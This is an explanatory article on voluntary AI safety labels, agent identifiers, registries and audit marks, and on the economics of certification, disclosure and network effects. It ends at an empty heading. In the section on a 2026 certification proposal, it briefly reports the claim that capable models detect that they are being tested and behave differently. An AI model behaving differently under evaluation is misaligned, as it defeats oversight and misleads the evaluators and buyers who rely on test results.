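# Voluntary Safety Labels, Identifiers and Audit Marks for AI

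## What AI safety labels, identifiers and audit marks are

Voluntary safety labels, identifiers and audit marks are tools companies use to give outsiders information about an AI system, or about the people who run it, when no law requires them to. A buyer choosing between two chatbots cannot see how carefully either developer tested its product. A website's operator cannot see who is behind a visiting AI agent, a program that browses, books or pays on somebody's behalf. Some AI developers and deployers (the businesses that put AI systems to use) provide such information even though producing it costs money, checking it costs more, and the result may embarrass them. Their reasons matter to anyone who hopes that voluntary schemes can do some of what regulation does.

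### Labels, identifiers and marks

A safety label is a short statement or symbol for users or buyers about how safe or how thoroughly tested an AI system is. Such labels are usually compared to the nutrition table on a food packet. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence for Children* (2022) used this comparison to propose a label for AI products, on the box and through a QR code, where parents and children could learn how the AI works and what options they have.

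That was only a design. A label now in use in advertising has a narrower message. In August 2026 the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association for online advertising, updated its voluntary framework, which asks advertisers to disclose AI-generated photographs and videos, digital replicas of dead people, and chatbots that a customer might take for a human (IAB, 2026). Advertisers may leave routine editing, background music and obvious cartoons unlabelled because, as the association's head of AI put it, "labeling everything teaches consumers to ignore labels". A viewer learns from such a label that AI made the picture, but not whether anybody tested the AI system for safety. It is still unsettled what a useful consumer label should include. A US bill of June 2026 would set up a pilot to find out where disclosures help, what they should contain and how often users should see them.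 The bill creates no duty to label, according to the summary from Rep. Lofgren's office, *Voluntary Consumer AI Disclosure Pilot Act* (2026).

An identifier is a name or cryptographic key that lets others tell which AI system they are dealing with, or whose it is. For a signed identifier, the company that runs an agent makes a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent's software uses the secret key to compute a signature for each request it sends to a website, and the website checks that signature against the published key. If the signature is valid, the request came from someone who holds the secret key. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard for automated visitors to websites, is the current example. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes also attaching an identifier to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session. A user could then find out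 whether the system has a safety certification, an investigator could learn whom to question after an accident, and anyone could find out who can shut down a faulty system.

An identifier alone carries no information about safety, since a fraudster's agent can sign its requests just as a bank's agent can. The benefit comes from what others can look up with the identifier, so they need a registry, which is a searchable list linking identifiers to facts about their holders.

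An audit mark is a sign that an outside assessor has checked a firm or a system against a stated standard. In January 2025 Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI. This is a standard for management systems. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a management system as the way an organisation runs the connected parts of its business to reach its objectives. Anthropic's certificate covers areas such as its policies, division of responsibilities, and procedures for testing and monitoring, and does not grade any particular Claude model.

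Other marks apply to products. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), which both writes standards and sells assessments, announced a check on how well a company controls the risks of a specific AI product, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Companies that pass may use the "BSI Mark of Trust". A separate BSI service tests whether a finished chatbot or summarising tool gives correct and consistent answers. A company could hold the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and do badly on either check, so "independently assessed" means little unless the reader knows what the assessor examined.

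### Who stands behind a mark

Anthropic's certificate illustrates three terms that people often mix up. Self-attestation is a firm's own statement that it meets a standard, unchecked by anyone else. Anthropic would have been self-attesting if it had only posted a statement on its website that its AI management meets ISO/IEC 42001. An outside laboratory may run some of the tests behind such a statement, but the claim that the results satisfy the standard is still the firm's. Carnahan and Phelps, who use the trade's term "supplier's declaration of conformity", think self-attestation suits cases where a failure would do little harm, or where there are suitable penalties or ways to pull a bad product off the market. A voluntary AI scheme has no law of its own behind it, so it cannot count on penalties or recalls.

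Anthropic obtained certification, which is an outside body's written confirmation that a firm or product meets a standard, from the audit company Schellman. Carnahan and Phelps describe how this sort of audit works: the certifier compares the written policies with the standard, examines whether the organisation carries them out, and keeps checking afterwards. The table of roles on the American National Standards Institute's Standards Portal rules out certification by the supplier or the buyer. In this vocabulary, "self-certification" is therefore a contradiction, and a large customer that inspects its own supplier does not issue a certificate.

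In accreditation, a higher body checks the certifiers themselves. Here that body is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which had accredited Schellman. ANAB assesses whether a certifier's auditors are competent and impartial, but does not inspect Anthropic.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO/IEC 42001 jointly with its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC. ISO does not issue certificates and forbids the use of its logo in connection with them, but it does write rules for the bodies that issue them. In July 2025 it published ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) describes as a supplement to the general rules for management-system certifiers, with requirements specific to AI. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page now lists it among the documents for certifiers who want accreditation in this field. Anthropic's certificate was issued six months before ISO/IEC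 42006 was published, so Schellman's first audit of the company predates the AI-specific rules for auditors.

Accreditation bodies are at the top of the chain. They have a standard of their own, and Carnahan and Phelps note that they declare their own compliance with it. Peer assessment, in which staff from similar bodies examine one another's work, makes up for some of the weakness of this self-attestation. Accreditation is also optional, and ISO says that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

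The company that wants a mark pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditor according to a fee schedule. A NIST slide defines the independent third party as having no interest in the sale between supplier and buyer, but adds that it does have a financial interest in the assessment. The buyer who relies on the mark neither chooses nor pays the certifier. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient rival, and accreditation is the main safeguard against this. The arrangement is still better than having a company assess its own work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says only that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, and warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

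Each scheme also needs a "scheme owner" to run it, which need not be the author of the standard. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, owns STAR for AI, which lists self-attestations and certifications side by side in a public registry. According to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company reaches Level 1 by answering a questionnaire about its own security controls. It can add a badge if software rates the answers well enough, a check that falls between self-attestation and an audit. Level 2 requires an outside assessment. When the Alliance launched that level in November 2025, it required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier, the questionnaire and the automated score, according to its *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. Microsoft says its office suite, Microsoft 365, has both the certificate and published questionnaire answers.

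The Alliance has since opened Level 2 to companies that start from an information-security certificate or an accountants' report on security controls, without ISO/IEC 42001, so two companies with the same badge may have passed different audits. The Cloud Security Alliance's submission guide, *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026), requires the auditor, not the company, to file the certificate. The resulting entries are short. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the company's name, the standard and the date, 21 October 2025.

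### What "without a mandate" covers

A mandate is a legal duty to adopt a measure, backed by a penalty. The EU's AI Act contains one for labels. According to Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules*, since August 2026 businesses must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must label deepfakes, or face fines. The European Commission's code of practice on how to do this is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still label. A scheme can also be mandatory even if private companies do the assessments. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of radio transmitters, which cannot go on sale in the United States without a certificate, although private companies issue the certificates.

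"Without a mandate" covers everything short of such a duty, including considerable pressure. For example, a bank might refuse to buy AI software from any supplier without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This is a gatekeeper requirement, a condition set by a private party that controls access to something, such as a browser maker, a card network, an insurer or a large customer. Biometric Update reports that buyers, investors and insurers increasingly want outside evidence about AI products. The supplier's choice counts as voluntary because it can sell to someone else and no authority will fine it for refusing. But if its whole market is five banks that all require the certificate, it has little real choice, and getting certified is poor evidence that it thought certification worthwhile.

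A law may also reward certification without requiring it. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, raises the possibility of making certification the basis for a liability safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some lawsuits if it has met a stated condition. Certification would remain voluntary under such a rule, but uncertified companies would carry more risk in court, so companies would have reason to look for the cheapest certificate that qualifies.

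When a later law makes a voluntary scheme compulsory, adoption counts as voluntary until the legal duty begins and as legal compliance afterwards. For example, BSI now offers a pilot assessment of biometric systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as remote face recognition. The duties for these systems were due in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, and BSI does not yet have the official status it needs to issue the legally required certificate. A developer who buys the assessment in 2026 does so voluntarily, though it would probably not have bought it without the coming law. Counting certificates from before and after the duty begins together would attribute the law's effect to voluntary adoption. Some advertising disclosures have already become compulsory. IAB issued its original framework in January 2026, and by August laws in New York, California and the EU required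 some of the disclosures it recommends.

### How a scheme can spread

Marks can work by three main routes. One is buyers' trust, which affects sales because customers prefer a marked product when they take the mark as evidence of a quality they cannot inspect. Economists call this signalling when the mark costs a poor seller more than a good one. BSI cites a survey in which 67 percent of business leaders said outside validation would make them trust AI tools more, but BSI sells validation, and the survey recorded stated opinions rather than purchases.

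A scheme has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as others use it. Websites gain little from checking agents' signatures when hardly any agents sign, and agents gain little from signing when hardly any websites check. Such a scheme may stall unless it reaches critical mass, the share of users beyond which adoption continues by itself.

Under gatekeeper requirements, companies join a scheme, whatever they think of it, because a powerful customer, insurer or network operator will not deal with them otherwise.

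How much each route can do depends on the tool.

| Scheme | Content | Who verifies it | Who sees it | Does its value grow with the number of users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety label | How safe or well tested a system is | Varies: nobody, the scheme owner or an outside assessor | Users and buyers | Somewhat, as people learn to recognise it |
| Identifier | Which system it is, or whose | The website or service that receives the signature | Websites, other agents, investigators | Strongly |
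| Registry | Facts about the holders of identifiers or certificates | The registry's operator, or auditors who file entries | Anyone who looks | Strongly |
| Self-attestation | The firm's claim to meet a standard | Nobody outside the firm | Mostly business customers | Little |
| Management certificate | The firm's way of managing AI meets a standard | A certifier, usually an accredited one | Business customers, insurers, investors | Somewhat, once many buyers accept the same certificate |
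| Product audit mark | One product passed a stated check | An outside assessor | Business customers, sometimes users | Somewhat, for the same reason |

### Spread, selection and conduct

A voluntary scheme can succeed by attracting many firms, by attracting the safer firms, or by changing how firms behave. Suppose 40 of 100 AI companies are careful and buy a certificate, while the 60 careless companies do not. If the careful companies already met the standard and changed nothing, the scheme has reached 40 percent of companies and distinguished the careful ones from the careless ones, but it has not improved anyone's conduct. Customers still benefit because they can tell the two groups apart.

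If forty careless companies instead buy the certificate after some bad press, from an auditor lax enough to pass them, uptake is still 40 percent, but the mark misleads customers. This is adverse selection, in which worse firms are more eager to join. However, if twenty of those companies fix their testing while preparing for the audit, this scheme improves safety more than the one that sorted the firms perfectly. Both schemes issue forty certificates, so counting certificates would not show the difference.

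Scheme owners mostly publish counts. NTIA, which presents ENERGY STAR, the US government's voluntary label for energy-efficient appliances, as a model for AI, repeats the programme's own count of about 1,700 manufacturers and 1,200 retailers as partners. LEED, a rating for environmentally sound buildings, counts more than 185,000 projects. These figures are good evidence of how widely the schemes have spread. ENERGY STAR also claims to have helped prevent 4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions since 1992. That is a claim about conduct, and judging it requires knowing what manufacturers and shoppers would have done without the label. Electricity use can at least be metered. NTIA quotes a warning from Gary Marchant and colleagues, who study non-binding rules for new technology, that the provisions of such programmes are often so general that outsiders cannot easily judge whether a firm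 complies. If an AI scheme's provisions are that general, outsiders can count its members but cannot find out whether membership changed what they do.

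## Why a developer would pay for a safety mark

For more than fifty years, economists have studied which sellers will pay to prove the quality of their goods, and when. Their examples are mostly used cars, job applicants and bonds, but the reasoning also applies to AI because a developer knows more about its system than a buyer does.

### Hidden quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained why good used cars may disappear from sale. Buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so they offer the same price for both. Some owners of good cars won't sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale. Buyers then offer less, and more owners withdraw. In his numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could benefit both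 sides. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5, and buyers will pay no more than 0.75 for it. What buyers will pay falls short of the price in the same way at every price, so nobody trades.

The market for AI systems can have a milder version of this problem. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a system they knew to be safe and 40 for one they knew to be unsafe, and half the sellers are safe. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will pay 70 for either. A developer that tests thoroughly gets the same 70 as one that skips testing, and has to leave the market if testing brings its costs to 80. Akerlof pointed out that in such markets a seller who provides good quality raises the average for all sellers, so the reward goes mostly to the whole group and hardly at all to that seller.

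"The Market for 'Lemons'" lists institutions that help when buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by not buying again. Licences and diplomas show employers what a worker can do, and a safety mark is meant to give buyers similar information about an AI system.

### When a mark separates safe sellers from unsafe ones

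In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when such a credential is informative. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, the employer can't tell which is which, and education doesn't make anyone more productive. A diploma can still be informative if the less productive workers find it harder to get, and here each unit of education costs them twice as much. If employers pay the higher wage only to applicants with 1.5 units, only the more productive workers find it worthwhile to get them.

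Suppose a safety mark costs a safe seller 15, for the fee and staff time, and an unsafe seller 70, because it fails the first audits and has to make its records look better and try again. Buyers pay 100 for a marked system and 40 for an unmarked one. A safe seller keeps 85 with the mark and 40 without it, so it buys the mark. An unsafe seller would keep 30 with the mark and 40 without it, so it doesn't. The mark separates the two groups as long as the price difference of 60 is more than the mark costs safe sellers and less than it costs unsafe ones.

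Now suppose a lax auditor lowers the unsafe sellers' cost of getting the mark to 20. At a price of 100 they would keep 80, so they all buy the mark too. Buyers learn that the mark no longer separates safe systems from unsafe ones, and the price of a marked system returns to 70.

| Situation | Price with mark | Price without mark | Safe seller keeps | Unsafe seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark exists | – | 70 | 70 | 70 |
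| Strict auditor | 100 | 40 | 85 | 40 |
| Lax auditor | 70 | 40 | 55 | 50 |

With the lax auditor, every seller is worse off than if the mark did not exist. But no seller gains by dropping it alone, because buyers take a missing mark as a sign of an unsafe system and pay 40. Spence found the same problem in his model of the job market, where everybody may get a diploma, even though it conveys no information, because employers think worse of those without one. Sellers would stop paying for the mark if buyers no longer thought worse of systems without it.

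Even the strict auditor's mark does not help everyone in this example. Safe sellers gain 15, unsafe sellers lose 30, and buyers pay what they expect a system to be worth with or without the mark. Society gains because a hospital can pick the safe system, careful developers with high costs can stay in business, and developers have a reason to improve. Without the mark, an unsafe developer gets 70 whether it fixes its system or not. With the mark, fixing the system and passing the audit raises its income from 40 to 85, so any repair that costs less than 45 pays for itself. Spence's model leaves this effect out because his workers cannot change their productivity. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let the seller choose its quality and found that a certifier raises the seller's incentive to provide good quality, though quality remains lower than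 if buyers could see it for themselves.

A mark can also harm careful firms that cannot afford it. A small developer for whom the audit costs 65 would keep only 35 of the marked price, so it sells unmarked at 40, although its system is safe. If supplying the system costs it 50, it closes. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show in a separate model that certification can make the market for uncertified goods collapse, and that this can reduce welfare by more than the certificates themselves cost.

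In these examples, safer sellers want the mark at least as much as the others do, but under adverse selection they want it less. Akerlof's example is health insurance for people over 65: as premiums rise, the healthy drop out and those who expect to need treatment stay. For an AI mark, suppose one developer is so well regarded that buyers already pay 95 for its system. The mark would add 5 to its price and cost 15, so it doesn't apply. An unknown developer with an unsafe system can raise its price from 40 to as much as 100 by paying a lax auditor 20, so it applies. If buyers notice who is joining, the marked price falls to 40 and the scheme fails, so this kind of adverse selection can last only while buyers are slow to learn.

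Spence restricted his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. A large AI developer sells to millions of people every day and has a reputation to protect. So the theory predicts that marks will appeal more to little-known firms, careful or careless, than to the best-known laboratories.

### Disclosure and unravelling

A developer could also publish its test results itself instead of paying for a mark. A well-known argument holds that when sellers can do this, nearly all of them will end up disclosing, even if no law requires it. Asseyer and Weksler, two economists who study certification, credit the argument to Viscusi (1978), Grossman and Hart (1980), Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

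Suppose safety scores run evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect, and it costs 10 to disclose a score in a form buyers can check. If every seller is silent, buyers expect 50. Sellers with scores above 60 then do better by disclosing, since they get more than 50 after paying the 10. Buyers now know that the silent sellers score between 0 and 60 and offer them 30. Sellers above 40 then disclose, the price offered to silent sellers falls to 20, and sellers above 30 disclose. The process stops at 20, when four in five sellers have disclosed. A seller with a score of 20 gets 10 whether it discloses or stays silent, because silent sellers now average 10.

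The cutoff score is always twice the cost of disclosure. If disclosure is free, everyone discloses except perhaps the seller with a score of 0. At a cost of 40, only sellers above 80 disclose, or one in five, and at 50 nobody does. A modest cost therefore leaves only the worst sellers silent, but when the cost is high, the silent group is large and includes sellers of quite safe systems.

For AI, the cost may well be closer to 40 than to 10. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, which argues for independent certification, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out that a firm that documents its system's limits gives regulators, competitors and people who may sue it a guide to its weaknesses. A known risk left unaddressed, they add, can also do a firm more damage than one it never acknowledged. A rival that publishes little avoids both problems.

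The argument also assumes that buyers can verify the score, and there may be no single score to verify. In *Adaptive Digital Safety Labels*, Judd and McGregor describe the difficulty from their work at UL Research Institutes, a safety-testing organisation. A small change in a prompt can greatly change a chatbot's answer, and expert raters frequently disagree on whether an exchange was safe. The same diet advice is much riskier for a user with an eating disorder than for others. Their solution is to measure specific hazards. For software that screens résumés, for example, they compare the scores it gives to identical résumés under names associated with different ethnic groups. Buyers could check and compare a figure like that, so unravelling might work for one hazard at a time, but it is much less likely to work for a general claim that a system is safe.

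Buyers must also notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it. Suppose half of them do, while the other half assume that a silent seller is average and would pay 50. If the price of a silent system settles midway between the two groups' valuations, the cutoff in the first example rises from 20 to about 47, and nearly half of all sellers stay silent. Silence is also harder to interpret if the developer may never have run the test. Buyers who think it may not have will pay more for a silent system, which gives a developer that expects a bad result a reason not to run the test.

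Finally, under both signalling and unravelling, a seller gains only from qualities its buyers care about. If an AI agent is likely to defraud or harass strangers, its buyer may not mind much. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for an agent that leaves strangers alone and 95 for one that doesn't. No developer will spend 15 on a mark to earn 5 more, even if the harm to strangers comes to 500. Even a mark that worked perfectly as a signal would fail here unless someone who bears the harm, or is held responsible for it, can affect the sale.

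### The certifier's own incentives

The examples so far took the auditor's strictness as given, but certifiers choose how strict to be, and developers choose the certifier. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this choice. Some certifiers in the model care more about the seller's interests and others more about the users'. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval makes users more willing to adopt it or pay more for it. The seller weighs the risk of rejection against these benefits.

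In theory, sellers with more attractive products go to friendlier certifiers, because users already like these products and need less persuading. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found data consistent with this. Among bodies that set technical standards, those friendlier to the technology's sponsors tended to produce higher-quality standards. So a famous AI developer that picks an easy auditor is not necessarily hiding something, though its certificate gives buyers little new information.

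The trade-off restrains developers only if buyers know which certifiers are strict. A buyer who sees only a STAR for AI Level 2 badge can't tell an easy audit from a hard one, so the developer loses nothing by choosing the easy one.

A certifier may also prefer to reveal very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in a certain class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality passes some minimum, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade. Using the scores from 0 to 100, suppose buyers assume that a seller without the mark has a score of 0, and the certifier passes everybody. A marked system then sells for the average, 50, and an unmarked one for nothing. The certifier can charge 45 and every seller will pay, even though buyers learn nothing from the mark. The result depends on the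 certifier having no rivals, since the paper also finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

Pass-or-fail marks are common. According to *Coarse Grades*, a study of how finely certifiers should grade, organisations that award them, such as Underwriters Laboratory, usually keep the exact test results confidential. The Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met the standard, while the mandatory US EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost. An AI audit mark without a published report would, like Energy Star, show only a pass.

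Certifiers also tend not to disclose failures. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) takes academic journals as its main example, since they rarely publish lists of the papers they turn down. Applicants prefer this secrecy because a known rejection carries a stigma. Top certifiers benefit too, because buyers who cannot see rejections suspect that anyone with a lesser mark has already failed at the top, which makes the top mark more valuable. Rejected sellers do move down to easier certifiers, as authors do with journals, so a registry of AI certificates that lists only successes would hide how many auditors a company tried first. Farhi and colleagues do not consider forced disclosure of rejections an easy remedy. In their model, it benefits sellers as a group but can leave buyers less informed about quality. One reason may be that sellers who fear a public rejection stop applying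 to the demanding certifier.

Certifiers reply that their reputation keeps them honest, since nobody will pay for a mark that buyers have stopped believing. Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds and are paid by the issuers, made this argument for years. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, accept part of it. In their model, good sellers want an accurate certifier because accuracy makes the certificate credible. Bad sellers want a certifier that good sellers use but that might miss the bad sellers' faults. The certifier earns from both, so its profit is highest when buyers and sellers think it fairly accurate but not too accurate. A certifier with a poor reputation therefore works to become more accurate, while one with a very good reputation deliberately becomes less accurate to win back bad sellers. Bouvard and Levy quote a former Moody's executive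 who described a similar change there, from a culture of getting ratings right to one that was "supposed to be 'business-friendly'".

In one model, competition between certifiers helps if each seller can use only one. Good sellers then choose the more accurate certifier, and bad sellers have to follow them. If sellers can collect several certificates, competition makes things worse, because each certifier becomes less precise to offset the precision of the others. The second case applies to AI developers, who can hold a management certificate, a security attestation and a product mark at once.

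The model also makes two assumptions that favor certifiers. The first is that they collect the fee before the result, so they gain nothing directly by passing a client. The second is that everyone later finds out whether the product was good. Investors find out when a bond defaults, but buyers of AI systems may never learn that an auditor overlooked weak testing, because weak testing does not always cause a visible accident. Mistakes that nobody discovers cannot hurt a certifier's reputation.

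### Pledges between racing developers

Developers may also have reasons to commit to safety that are unrelated to buyers. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled races between two developers to dominate a market, lasting an average of 100 rounds. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, at a cost of 1, or skips them and moves one and a half times as fast. The two divide a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed. The first to reach the goal wins a prize of 10,000, or they split it if they tie. A developer that skips precautions risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

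With a one-in-two chance of disaster, their formulas give the following average earnings per round.

| | Rival follows precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer follows precautions | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer skips them | 76.2 | 38.5 |

A developer earns more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. But two careless developers earn 38.5 each, while two careful ones would earn 51 each. This conflict arises when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, developers learn to be careful without outside pressure. Below it, two careless developers earn more than two careful ones, and Han and colleagues treat risk-taking as the desirable outcome. They therefore object to punishing all risk-taking. To avoid suppressing useful innovation, regulators would need to know the true risk in advance.

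One proposed alternative is a pledge, modeled as a race between two developers. Before the race, each may promise to follow precautions in every round, and the promise binds only if both make it. If a developer breaks the promise, its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that never promised can take risks without penalty. The model includes developers that pledge and keep their word, pledge and cheat, or openly refuse. The most important strategy is to pledge, punish cheats, and skip precautions when racing a developer that won't pledge. Developers copy the strategies that earn the most, so those strategies spread through a population of 100.

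Open risk-takers come to dominate when the risk is low. When it is high, the dominant developers take precautions without any pledge. At risk levels in between, developers who pledge and punish dominate, at least in the lower part of the conflict range. A developer gains nothing there by refusing to pledge, because its rival then skips precautions too and both earn 38.5. Two developers who pledge earn 51 each, less the small cost of pledging.

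The pledge works only if punishing a cheat doesn't slow the punisher too much. In one version, punishment cuts the punisher's speed from 1 to 0.7 and the cheat's from 1.5 to 0.5, so the honest developer ends up faster. In another, both lose 1, so the punisher stops while the cheat still moves at 0.5, and some cheats survive. Han and colleagues found similar results when an institution does the punishing.

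A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is supposed to keep to the standard even if its rivals cut corners, so it can end up with the 0.6 payoff in the table. The pledge protects developers from that outcome because it lapses when the rival refuses.

The model leaves out several difficulties that a real scheme would face. Developers can see whether a rival broke its pledge in the previous round, which in reality would probably take something like an audit. The pledge covers only two developers; Han and colleagues leave larger groups to future work. A later overview of the research group's work, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), acknowledges that these models allow only fully safe or fully unsafe development, although most companies are somewhere in between.

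In the model, a disaster also hurts only the developer that took the risk, which affects the paper's conclusion about low-risk races. At a 20 percent risk, two careless developers each earn about 10.6 more per round than two careful ones, or about 1,060 over the race. If each disaster also cost outsiders 5,300, roughly half the prize, the expected harm would cancel that gain. Precautions would then be the better choice in a race where Han and colleagues recommend letting developers take the risk.

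### The 2026 case for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply much of this theory to AI policy in a paper the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026. They argue that the market doesn't reward careful AI firms because those firms cannot prove that they are careful, and that independent certification of real-world results would fix this.

The claim that buyers cannot tell careful firms from careless ones comes from Akerlof, and the evidence for it is mostly surveys. In one survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 27 percent felt they had expertise in the subject, and 14 percent rated their ability to assess the risks as good. This supports the claim that investors struggle to judge AI safety, but the sample is small and the survey does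 not show that investors would pay more for a certified company. The respondents also expected careful companies to do better partly because they avoid expensive accidents, which does not require a certificate.

The paper then argues that today's tests measure the wrong thing. They examine a model's outputs before release, while trust depends on what happens once people use the system, and capable models increasingly detect that they are being tested and behave differently. This is a serious criticism, and it applies to certifiers too. The paper answers the objection that certification is not yet feasible by pointing out that leading developers already produce evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records, which a certifier would only have to standardise and check. The lowest tier of the proposed scheme would rely on this kind of evidence. But much of it comes from the tests the paper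 has just called unreliable, so the entry-level mark would have the same weakness.

The proposal would also require evidence at the higher tiers that a system benefits people, because a system can meet every current standard without benefiting anyone. This requirement may help a hospital choose software, but it makes the mark harder to interpret as a measure of safety. The proposal is partly modeled on LEED, which lets a building make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. It does include a minimum standard on risk that every certified system must meet, but a buyer who cares about safety would need to know how high that minimum is.

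To show that no existing scheme does all this, the paper scored ten of them. Only the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label got the top score for sending a signal to the market, and ISO/IEC 42001 got no credit. That seems too harsh, given that Anthropic publicly announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The paper's claim that none of the ten requires proof of benefit is better supported.

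They recognise that certifiers can fall under the industry's influence, and ask for public-interest governance, disclosure of conflicts of interest and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. They don't say who would pay the certifier. If the developer pays, as it does now, the problems described by Lerner and Tirole and by Bouvard and Levy remain.

The paper calls the possibility that buyers may not care enough "perhaps the most practical objection", since price, speed, convenience and brand still drive many decisions. It proposes building the certificate into procurement rules, investors' checks, insurance pricing and regulation, and concedes that a mark outside these systems would be commercially weak. It cites as a precedent SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects customer data, which spread because large business customers began to require it of suppliers.

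This answer relies on gatekeepers rather than ordinary buyers. SOC 2 is a reasonable precedent for how a certificate can spread that way, but it does not show that the safer firms joined or that suppliers protected data better. A gatekeeper requirement can also weaken the sorting of safe developers from unsafe ones. In the example with the strict auditor, the unsafe developer declined the mark because it would keep 30 with it and 40 without it. If large customers refuse to buy any unmarked system, that developer earns nothing without the mark, so it pays the 70 and keeps 30. As more unsafe developers do the same, buyers learn less from the mark. If those developers spend the 70 on better paperwork rather than on repairing their systems, customers are in effect paying more for a lax audit.

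## Why an identifier or registry needs many users

A developer can benefit from a safety mark that no other developer holds, provided that buyers believe it, but an identifier is useful only if both agent operators and the websites their agents visit take part. In the 1980s, economists thinking mostly of telephones and computers worked out why such products spread quickly or not at all.

### Direct and two-sided network effects

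A telephone becomes more useful to its owner each time another household gets one. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes this direct effect from two others. A popular computer attracts more software, which benefits its buyers indirectly. Buyers of a popular car find more mechanics who can repair it. Foreign carmakers at first lost sales because customers knew that their service networks were small.

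Agent identifiers could become more valuable with wider use in all three ways. Two agents that want to check each other before a deal both need identifiers, just as two callers both need telephones. If a registry were widely used, developers would write more software that reads its entries, and investigators who traced agents every week would get better at it.

Signed requests to websites have a two-sided network effect, as payment cards do. A cardholder cares how many shops accept the card, not how many other people carry it, while the shops care how many customers carry it. Similarly, a company that operates agents benefits when a rival operator starts signing only if the additional signatures lead more websites to check.

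Whether people join depends on how many others they expect to join. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer who would pay *r* for a product that nobody else used will pay *r* + *v*(*y*) if they expect it to have *y* users, where *v* grows more and more slowly as *y* increases. The model can have several outcomes in which buyers' expectations come true. For example, if buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, which leads it to dominate.

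### An example with agents and websites

Suppose signing requests costs an operator 20 a year and brings it 100 times the share of websites that check signatures. If half of all websites check, signing brings the operator 50. Suppose also that checking costs a website 10 and brings it 50 times the share of agents that sign, mainly because the site suffers less abuse.

| Share of the other side taking part | Operator's net gain from signing | Website's net gain from checking |
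|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −20 | −10 |
| 20 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 30 percent | 10 | 5 |
| Everybody | 80 | 40 |

If nobody takes part, an operator that starts signing loses 20 and a website that starts checking loses 10, so nobody starts. If everybody takes part, an operator that stops signing loses 80, so nobody stops. Both situations are stable, although everyone prefers the second. Participation below the critical mass of 20 percent falls back to zero.

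Suppose that a network provider, a company whose servers stand between websites and their visitors, turns checking on for 30 percent of all websites. Signing now brings an operator 30 at a cost of 20, so all operators sign. Websites outside the provider's network then gain 40 by checking, so they start checking too. The provider could later turn its default off, because its own customers would want to turn checking back on.

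Real operators and websites differ in their costs, which makes widespread adoption easier to start. If signing costs operators anywhere from 10 to 30, and checking costs websites from 5 to 15, the critical mass falls from 20 to 12.5 percent. A provider with only 15 percent of websites can then start full adoption. A quarter of operators find signing worthwhile, their signatures make checking worthwhile for three quarters of websites, and everyone else follows.

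The push is much harder if websites are lenient towards unsigned agents. The figure of 100 is the difference between how a checking website treats signed and unsigned agents. If unsigned agents get half of that advantage, signing brings an operator only 50 times the share of websites that check. The provider's 30 percent then brings a benefit of 15, which is less than the cost of 20. Operators won't sign unless more than 40 percent of websites check, so the push fails.

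### What can start a scheme

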